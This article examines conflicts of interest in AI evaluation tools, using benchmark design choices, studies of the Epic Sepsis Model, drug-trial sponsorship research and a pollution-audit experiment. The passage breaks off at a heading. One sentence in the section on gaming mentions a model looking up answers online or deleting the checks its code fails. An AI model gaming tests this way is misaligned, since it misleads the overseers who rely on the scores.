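# Conflicts of interest in the tools used to evaluate AI

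## What an evaluation tool is made of and what counts as a stake

An AI evaluation measures how well, or how safely, an AI system does some task. Hospitals use evaluations to decide whether to switch on a program that warns of a dangerous infection, companies use them to choose between language models, and the EU's AI Act relies on them to sort risky models from ordinary ones. An evaluation tool is everything that turns a system's outputs into a reported score, which is usually a number. The most common tool for language models is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

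Whoever builds an evaluation tool may have a large stake in the score it produces. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, describes benchmarks as central to how companies release and market AI. It cites an estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark. The worry about conflicts of interest is that a party with such a stake may also make the choices that affect the score. These many choices fall into seven categories: the outcome definition, the data, the unit of analysis, the metric, the threshold, the grader and the report.

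### Outcome, data and unit

The outcome definition is the rule that decides which cases count as real. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, has several official definitions, which identify different patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning program built into a widely used hospital records system, on 198,494 hospital visits. They counted 5,832 cases of sepsis under one definition and 2,366 under another. The model's AUROC, an accuracy measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across definitions. The rule also has to specify when a warning counts. *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* describes a team that counted an alarm as correct if it came up to 48 hours before sepsis began and as false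 if it came earlier. A maker could defend a limit of 24 or 72 hours just as easily.

The next component is the data, meaning who or what is included in the test. About two thirds of the visits that Dutta and colleagues studied were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 with everyone included and the sepsis definition the model was trained on. It was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Including the people who went home probably raised the score because they are easy to rank below people with sepsis.

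Benchmark makers have the same freedom with test questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) criticises Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, because its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models got wrong. Suppose models A and B each solve half of some pool of questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the benchmark keeps only the questions that A fails, A scores zero and B still scores about 50%. This gap between two equally good models can arise without anyone intending it.

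The unit of analysis is what an evaluation counts as one case. A sepsis model produces a new prediction every 15 minutes, so its evaluator can count patients' stays, single predictions or single alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tried the first two on the same hospital data in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* and got an AUROC of 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction.

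### Metric and threshold

The metric is the formula that turns right and wrong answers into a number. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are ill with the disease in question. The model gives each patient a risk score, and staff receive an alert for everyone whose score is above a threshold. Here is what happens at two settings:

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
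| Ill patients flagged (of 50) | 30 | 40 |
| Well patients flagged (of 950) | 95 | 285 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 70% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 24% | about 12% |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags, which is 30 of 50 at the high threshold. Specificity is the share of well patients whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950. PPV is the share of flagged patients who are ill, here 30 of 125.

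Both columns describe the same model. A brochure could accurately advertise 90% specificity or 80% sensitivity, but a nurse answering alerts at the low threshold would find a well patient about seven times in eight. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is misleading here because the model scores 88.5% at the high threshold, while a program that never flagged anyone would score 95%.

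PPV also depends on how common the disease is. If the same model is used on a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, and sensitivity stays at 60% and specificity at 90%, it flags 120 ill patients and 80 well ones. PPV rises from 24% to 60% even though the model hasn't improved, so whoever chooses the ward largely determines the PPV.

AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen well one. To calculate it, an evaluator plots sensitivity against the share of well patients flagged at every possible threshold, then measures the area under the curve. The table gives two points on that curve, and joining them to the corners with straight lines gives an area of 0.80.

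In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) recommend reporting AUROC, but they say that no AUROC, however high, shows that a model is useful, because the measure ignores the consequences of missed cases and false alarms. It also ignores the size of the risk estimates. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though the sickest patient would then seem to be in almost no danger.

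Those harms matter when setting the threshold. In the example, lowering it finds 10 more ill patients but causes 190 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra patient found. Whether that is worthwhile is a medical question. The Youden index, a popular statistical shortcut, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0.5 at both settings, so it can't be used to choose between them. Van Calster and colleagues reject the index in any case, because it treats the two kinds of error as equally bad.

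Their example is a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help decide how extensive the surgery should be. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds anywhere from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, compared with up to 1.5 at 40%. Because doctors disagree this much, a vendor could make a respectable case for almost any threshold.

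### Grader and report

A grader then decides whether each output is right. The grader may be a person, a test program or a judge model, which is an AI model that marks the work of others. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined what happens when the grader changes. Four maintainers, who decide what code goes into their software projects, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to those projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark graded by automated tests.

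The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, because they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what AI can do, since the models had one attempt and no feedback. But "passes the tests" and "a maintainer would accept it" are both reasonable meanings of success, and scores under the two differed by an average of 24 percentage points.

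The last part is the report. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, treats analysing and reporting results as a separate stage, after choosing the benchmark and running it. At this stage, the evaluator has to decide how to report repeated attempts. If a model solves a certain kind of task 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, the evaluator could report that figure, the 94% chance that it solves such a task at least once in three tries, or the 22% chance that it succeeds on all three.

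Readers also won't see the settings that the evaluator tried and dropped unless the report includes them. In its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final configuration.

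### When a stake becomes a conflict of interest

A stake is a gain or loss, in money, standing or future business, that depends on how an evaluation comes out. Developers have an obvious stake in their benchmark scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes investors who direct capital partly by these scores, and customers who use them as a stand-in for qualities they can't check themselves. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls benchmarks important for marketing. Evaluators can also have a stake if the companies they test pay them or buy other services from them. For example, OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems used to test its own models.

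Having a stake isn't yet a conflict of interest. The standard account comes from medicine, where the political theorist Dennis Thompson set it out in 1993. *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2004) reprints his definition of a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to have undue influence on professional judgement about a primary interest. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes wording that gives a patient's welfare and the validity of research as examples of a primary interest.

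The US Institute of Medicine adopted a close variant of the older wording in 2009. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of its report, refers to circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, whereas the older wording referred to a tendency. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, adds that the risk must be substantial and the belief in it reasonable, so suspicion alone is not enough.

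In AI evaluation, the primary interest is a valid measurement, which the evaluator owes to whoever will rely on the score. The stake is the secondary interest, and there is usually nothing wrong with it in itself. Companies, for example, are supposed to want sales. A stake needn't be financial. The US Office of Research Integrity's *RCR Casebook* includes professional advancement and social recognition, and notes that researchers may let such interests take over without knowing it. Rules focus on money mainly because it is easier to measure.

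On both the 1993 and the 2009 account, a conflict exists whether or not the stake has influenced anything. People accused of a conflict often find this unfair and ask critics to judge their work, not their finances. The National Academies answer that the people affected usually can't judge the work, or can't until the damage is done, and that many professional decisions are close, with plausible reasons on each side.

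This answer is somewhat weaker for AI than for medicine, because outsiders can rerun a public benchmark but not a clinical trial. It is strong again when the test questions are secret. *IBIB* (2026), which presents a private benchmark of business AI systems, concedes that readers can't disprove results from a private test set.

Conflicts also come in degrees. The National Academies ask how large the secondary interest is, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. They also ask how much harm could follow and who checks the work. Discretion matters most for evaluation tools. According to the chapter, a lead investigator in a clinical trial can quietly decide such things as which patients are eligible, what the end points are, which statistical analysis to use and how to report the results. These decisions are nearly the same as the parts of an evaluation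 tool listed above. A vendor that follows a protocol somebody else fixed in advance therefore has a milder conflict than a vendor that has the same money at stake but makes these decisions itself. Sometimes the conflict is worth accepting. Thompson gives the case of an inventor whose knowledge a trial can't do without, and developers can say something similar about their own models.

### Fraud, error and gaming

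Thompson says that if a stake actually distorts someone's judgement, the case becomes a different kind of offence, possibly negligence, misconduct or bribery. This fits an evaluator who invents data or takes money for a score, but is less suited to one who sincerely prefers a metric that happens to favour the product. It would be wrong to call that fraud, though "risk" is too weak a word if the stake did influence the choice. The parts of an evaluation tool leave plenty of room for such influence, since there are honest arguments for each choice.

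An evaluation tool can be wrong without anyone having a stake in the results. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark that the company had earlier urged others to adopt. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests rejected working code because they required details that the instructions never mentioned, and others passed incomplete code because they checked too little. The first fault lowers scores and the second raises them, which is roughly what one would expect from carelessness or the difficulty of writing tests. Errors that all favoured one party would deserve more suspicion, though they wouldn't prove a motive.

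Incompetence can inflate scores just as a stake can. The International Network describes one of the most common mistakes, in which evaluators adjust their prompts and settings on the same questions that they then use for the final score. Someone with nothing to gain can do this. Training corrects incompetence, but it does not remove an evaluator's stake.

Gaming is done by the party being measured, and it can happen even when the test is sound and its maker has no conflict of interest. A developer can game a test by training a model on material that closely resembles the questions, and a model can do so by looking up answers online or deleting the checks that its code fails. Dave and colleagues built a simulated market in which a gap opens between benchmark scores and customer satisfaction, even though no company has cheating as a strategy. The gap opens because the benchmarks reward a different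 mix of abilities from the one customers need, and companies learn which investments raise scores fastest. The simulation shows that this mechanism is plausible, but it can't show how much the mechanism contributes to the gap in real markets.

### Three awkward cases

A vendor that publishes an unfavourable evaluation of its own product still has a conflict of interest, because it stood to gain from a better result and controlled the tool. Publication is good evidence that the stake didn't determine this particular report. It is weak evidence about any evaluations the vendor may have withheld, or about whether a different outcome definition would have made the result worse. *IBIB* discloses that its authors all work for Iterate.ai, which sells business AI systems and built the benchmark to check its own releases. The paper leaves out Iterate.ai's results. This removes the temptation to favour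 the company's own product in the published scores, but it doesn't remove every commercial interest in how other companies' systems score.

An academic who sells a rival product also has a conflict, because they benefit from a low score. The definition covers secondary interests that favour a low score as well as those that favour a high one. Working at a university, or outside the vendor, therefore doesn't rule out a conflict. An academic who has no product but has built a reputation on exposing bad models has a milder conflict of the same kind.

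The hardest case is a vendor that gives away an open-source evaluation tool, which hospitals then run on their own patients. The vendor still has a stake, even though it earns nothing from the tool and never handles the results, because a good score may help sell its model. The hospital controls the data and the report, but the vendor has already chosen the outcome definition, the unit of analysis, the metric and perhaps a starting threshold. Because the code is open, the hospital can inspect and change all of these, which reduces the vendor's discretion and makes the vendor easier to hold to account. How much it does so depends on whether the hospital has anyone with the time and skill to examine the code. If the hospital runs the tool unchanged, the vendor has still made most of the decisions.

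## Does a stake in the result change the result?

Many readers trust a company's test of its own product less than an outsider's test. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The tester prefers one result.
2. The evaluation tool leaves the tester choices that affect the result.
3. These choices drift towards the preferred result, whether or not the tester notices.
4. The reader can't see the drift, and so can't correct for it.

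AI evaluation commonly involves both stakes in the result and choices that can affect it. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks itself, describes how choices at every stage of benchmarking can change the score.

Readers usually can't see how developers made these choices. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 published results. In 180 cases, both a developer and an outside tester had reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum answer length. The outside testers' entries included only 17% of them on average, so outside testers aren't very transparent either.

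The claim that testers' choices tend to favor the result they want needs the most evidence. An honest tester's choices might raise some scores and lower others, and a cautious company might even make choices that disfavor its own product, since an inflated score could embarrass it later.

### How large the discount should be

Bayes' rule turns this argument into numbers. It multiplies the odds that a product is good by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often good products get a certain report than bad ones do:

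odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if good ÷ chance of the report if bad)

Suppose a neutral tester reports success for 90% of good products and 30% of bad ones. A favourable report is then 3 times as likely for a good product as for a bad one, so it raises a 50% chance that the product is good to 75%. If the product's maker reports success for 95% of good products and 70% of bad ones, a favourable report is only about 1.36 times as likely for a good product, and it raises the same 50% chance to about 58%. The table adds a rival company whose bias is equal and opposite to the maker's. All the rates are invented.

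| Tester | Reports success if good | Reports success if bad | Chance it is good after a favourable report | Chance it is good after an unfavourable report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| Maker | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Rival | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

Readers should trust the maker less than a neutral tester mainly when its report is favourable. If the maker reports that its own product failed, they should believe it almost as much as they would a neutral tester. Its favourable reports deserve less trust only because it passes more bad products. If it passed 95% of good products but still only 30% of bad ones, a product it passed would have a 76% chance of being good, slightly higher than one passed by the neutral tester. This could happen if the maker knew how to get the best out of a good product.

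A reader who discounts a maker's praise for its own product still treats it as evidence. In the table, the praise raises the probability from 50% to 58%. Discounting would be the fallacy of judging a claim by its source if the reader concluded that the product was bad because its maker had praised it. Only readers who have to take the report on trust need the discount, since those who rerun the test on their own data can ignore who ran it first.

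Critics have stakes too, so the same rule applies to them. A rival's unfavourable report lowers the probability only from 50% to 42%, while a rival's praise is the strongest favourable evidence in the table. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, which examines reviews of artificial sweeteners and body weight, allows for this by putting reviews funded by competing industries in a separate group. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. The difference is in the expected direction, but four reviews are far too few for a useful estimate.

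### Drug trials

Medicine has by far the most evidence on whether a stake in the result changes it. Medical researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In 2017 Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 of them for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies. If 60% of other studies favoured a product, about 76% of sponsored ones would.

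Sponsored studies reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often as other studies, and their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had too little data to tell whether sponsorship affects the reporting of harms.

Standard quality checks did not explain the gap. These checks cover things such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly and whether many patients dropped out. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most checks and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who gets which drug. A reader who relied on the checks would therefore have found nothing wrong with the sponsored studies as a group.

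But sponsors may fund products they expect to win. Suppose everyone uses the neutral test from the table, and 80% of the products that companies test are good, compared with 50% of those that independent researchers test. Then 78% of the companies' reports and 60% of the independent ones will be favourable, a ratio of 1.3 without any bias.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports results that favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding, and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding. These figures can't separate the effect of bias from that of good judgement about what to test. Such judgement plausibly plays a part, since companies usually run large trials on drugs that did well in smaller ones. Cochrane concludes that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but its comparison alone can't establish that sponsorship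 is the cause.

A better test is to compare trials of the same two drugs that different companies paid for. If the companies were only backing likely winners, their trials should mostly agree about which drug is better. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues took 30 abstracts of company-sponsored trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. They hid the drugs' names and doses, then asked two doctors which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors agreed every time, and they picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%), including 19 of the 21 that had passed peer review.

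When different companies sponsored trials comparing the same two drugs, the drug that did better tended to change with the sponsor. Selection can't easily explain this, although each company might have picked patients for whom its drug really was better.

Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for choices that could have helped the sponsor. Several concerned the dose of the competing drug. Evidence from the 1990s suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day and caused more side effects above that, but some trials allowed up to 12 mg. Trials by risperidone's maker used 2 to 6 mg. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg.

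Some trials also defined success generously. Two counted a drug as equivalent to its competitor if it achieved just over 60% of the competitor's effect. Most of these choices were subtle, and the researchers warn that they can't prove any of them changed a result.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, applied the same idea to a much larger set of trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor outperformed its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded and in one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when it was tested against the same competitors without its maker's involvement. It was also 73% more likely to be the most effective drug in the trial.

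The effect was larger when Oostrom compared only industry trials with each other, which makes sense because rival sponsors want opposite results. Companies also picked stronger drugs to test and weaker ones to test them against, so the selection objection is partly right. But selection can't explain a gap that remains when the drugs are the same.

Oostrom explains the gap differently from Heres and colleagues. Recorded differences in dose, trial length and type of patient explained almost none of it. Most of it disappeared when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Companies were more likely to publish a trial if their drug had done well, so the published record as a whole was misleading, even though each trial in it could be sound. The effect was also smaller among trials that researchers had registered in advance, and registration makes it harder to hide a bad result.

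Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), however, found no statistically significant overall link between commercial funding and larger reported benefits. Their review, *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, which Lundh also co-wrote, pooled eight studies covering 2,725 trials. They did find a link in studies that assessed whether the funder could have influenced the trial. Where that risk was high, trials exaggerated benefits by 12% on average, with a plausible range of 3% to 21%. Studies that looked only at who paid found no exaggeration. The reviewers say their results need confirmation, but this difference fits the argument for discounting, which requires the interested party to have choices as well as a preference.

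Animal research on statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, shows the opposite pattern. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found smaller benefits in the industry's studies. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others. That difference could be chance, but it suggests that a stake can affect how a study words its conclusions without inflating its numbers.

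### The Gujarat auditors

None of these studies randomly assigned who paid for a trial. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) came close to doing this for pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who measures pollutants in the plant's water and air on three visits. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

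The rules included safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

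The researchers and the state regulator randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors.

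Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit and 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported a plant as within the limit in 29% of their readings.

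The new system cut these false readings by about 80%, but suspiciously many dust readings still fell just under the limit.

Plants also polluted less once the regulator got better information. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system. The drop was mainly in water pollution and in the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped these, the estimated drop shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

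Duflo and colleagues introduced the random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, an auditor paid from a central pool would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

The bonus for accuracy started a year later, which allows a rougher comparison. When it began, reported pollution in the plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, though something else could have changed at the same time.

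Several audit firms in the trial worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported plants as compliant 18 percentage points less often under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come from attracting more honest auditors. It also didn't come simply from auditors having more money, since a firm could have spent the extra income on better work in both groups of plants.

The trial is strong evidence that a tester's incentives can change the result. But the new system also added supervision and a fee that covered the cost of the work, so the trial doesn't establish that independence alone would have been enough. Many of the false readings also seem to have been invented. Inventing readings is a cruder problem than honest people drifting towards convenient choices, and the trial provides little evidence about how common such drift is.

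### How far these findings carry over to AI

Writers on AI often cite the medical evidence. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), for example, uses studies of drug and nutrition research to argue that industry ties could skew research on language technology. The comparison is reasonable, but the effect may not be the same size in AI. A drug trial costs millions and takes years, while a developer can run a benchmark dozens of times and publish one score. That leaves more room for bias, although outsiders can catch some inflated scores by rerunning a public benchmark.

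The most direct evidence of drift in AI comes from embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search or sort it by meaning. Some of these models take a short written instruction with each task. MTEB, a leading benchmark for embedding models, uses only one instruction per task, which the model's developer can choose. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six models on 11 tasks, with about 40 sensible instructions for each task. For most models, the published score was above the median score from these instructions.

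The choice of instruction also affected the ranking. When one model used its best instructions and the others kept their usual ones, it rose from fifth place to third. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that this needn't be deliberate, because a developer may just publish the score from whichever wording worked best during development. Some published scores were far below the median, which suggests that nobody had searched for the best result in those cases. A neutral tester who chose the wording carefully would probably beat the median too, so the study is better evidence that scores shift with the wording than that a stake in the result causes the shift.

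Epoch AI found much less of a problem on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. It compared developers' published scores for models released between 2023 and 2025 with scores from its own runs. Most matched closely, and it concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. One exception was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 65% and Epoch AI measured about 55%. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't tell which ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) states that outside evaluations often give substantially lower scores than developers do, but it cites a 2024 paper by Mai and Liang and presents no new measurements. Epoch AI's comparison therefore deserves more weight, at least for GPQA.

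The agreement on GPQA is consistent with the argument for discounting developers' scores. GPQA's questions are public and multiple-choice, so a developer has little discretion in running the test and a false score is easy to expose. A developer's score on a secret test, or one with a complicated grading system, deserves a larger discount. Rerunning a benchmark also can't detect every kind of inflation. A model that had trained on the questions would score too high no matter who ran the test, and a rerun can't recover results that a developer never published.

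Research on medical AI is closer to the drug studies, and its results are mixed. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pools studies of programs that look for broken bones in medical images. Industry-funded studies found higher sensitivity than the others (94% versus 89%) but lower specificity (86% versus 90%). The uncertainty ranges overlap, and a lower threshold for flagging a fracture would produce the same pattern without improving the product.

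*Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* finds that the most favourable claims about detecting blockages in medium-sized blood vessels often come from manufacturers. Independent comparisons of competing stroke products mostly find them similar. This is the reviewers' general impression of the literature, not a pooled estimate.

Developers can also get better results without biased choices. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a review of tools for diagnosing fungal infections, notes that developers who test their own tool are expert users who know how to prepare samples and interpret output, so they avoid mistakes that ordinary clinicians will make. A hospital should expect a lower score than the developers got, even if it trusts them completely. This matters because independent studies are often in the minority. In *A scoping review of artificial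 intelligence as a medical device*, which covers programs that analyse images of the eye, only 50 of 131 studies were independent of the manufacturer.

AI still seems to lack a pooled estimate like Cochrane's, or a comparison like Oostrom's in which different parties test the same products in the same way. The data needed for either are scarce. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines 40 technical reports on language models that anyone can download, and finds that only eight include any third-party evaluation. In 22 of the 40, some or all of the scores for competing models were copied from other reports, which may have used different test conditions.

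Reuel and colleagues examined nearly 50,000 pairings of a model with a benchmark and found that 98.2% had a score from only one party. They could compare scores from different organisations in 181 groups of results, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of these groups. They didn't report whether the developers' scores were usually higher.

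## Choosing the outcome and the metric: the Epic Sepsis Model and other cases

Researchers have repeatedly tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product, and its evaluation scores have varied widely. Epic Systems sells medical records software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Its sepsis model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and each hospital sets its own alert threshold. Epic benefits if hospitals trust the model, and it also decided how to measure the accuracy it reported to them.

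### Version 1 and the Michigan study

Epic built the first version from records of more than 400,000 patient visits to three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic decided who had sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals enter to charge for treatment, and dated its start to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. With these definitions, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet for customers.

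Both choices have practical advantages. Billing codes let a company label hundreds of thousands of visits without paying doctors to reread the records. An antibiotic order has an exact time, unlike the start of an infection.

If nobody recognises a patient's sepsis, the hospital probably won't bill for it, so the patient counts as not having sepsis. The evaluator then records an alarm from the model as false and the absence of one as correct. Epic told TechTarget that the model's purpose was to identify harder-to-recognise patients who might otherwise have been missed, but Epic's outcome definition couldn't measure whether it did so.

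In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospitals' patients. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, as HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis if the records met the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) criteria for tracking it, or if the patient had a diagnosis code and showed signs of inflammation and a failing organ at about the same time. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

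The hospital set its alert threshold at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. At that setting, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The Michigan team also checked whether the model found patients whom clinicians were slow to treat, which is close to the purpose Epic described. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received timely antibiotics. About 60% of the patients it missed got timely antibiotics anyway, but clinicians treated the remaining 680 or so late or not at all. So the model caught about 21% of the patients for whom a warning could have made the most difference.

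In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," he explained. He called a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise, and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. On Twitter he asked people not to mock Epic, though he thought its models deserved extra scrutiny because the company also controls the platform on which hospitals run other developers' models.

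Results from other hospitals at least partly support Singh's explanation. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and got an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, the top of Epic's range. Using the Sepsis-3 definition, Currey and Tarabichi got 0.77 in an emergency department. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), an early test in five hospitals, reported that the model was moderately accurate and better than the warning score those hospitals already used.

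But these studies differ in their patients as well as their definitions. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, among nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common. To see how much a single choice matters, researchers have to change that choice and keep the model and the patients the same, as three studies have done.

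### Which predictions count

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined how the model's measured performance changes with the time at which the evaluator stops counting predictions. They used version 1 of the model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. For each stay they took the model's highest score before a cut-off, and they calculated the results for three different cut-offs. Sensitivity and PPV are given at the hospital's usual threshold of 6.

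| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row includes predictions that the model made when the patient already had sepsis. These are useless to someone deciding whether to start treatment.

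Stopping at the criteria is more common, and the 2021 Michigan study did this too. However, doctors often act before a patient meets them. In 85% of the sepsis stays, they had already ordered a blood culture, antibiotics, fluids or a test for lactate, which builds up when tissues are short of oxygen. The model did no better than guessing in the bottom row, which leaves out everything after the first such order.

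The likely reason is that the model uses doctors' orders as input. A doctor who suspects sepsis might order a blood culture at noon, and the patient might meet the criteria at one o'clock. If the order makes the model's score jump at half past twelve, an evaluator who counts every score up to the time the criteria are met will credit the model with an early warning, even though it tells the doctor nothing new. *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects some of the data encode clinicians' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally.

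Another possible reason is that sepsis is simply harder to predict earlier. By the first sign of treatment, a typical sepsis patient's record held 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, suggests that a good part of the fall in Epic's model may have nothing to do with copying doctors.

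The strictest cut-off isn't obviously the right one either. A doctor who has ordered a blood culture may still be undecided about antibiotics, and an alert at that point could speed up the decision. When the researchers moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was 0.55. That is still poor, but readers who see only the 0.47 figure should know that it comes from the strictest cut-off.

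### Which patients have sepsis

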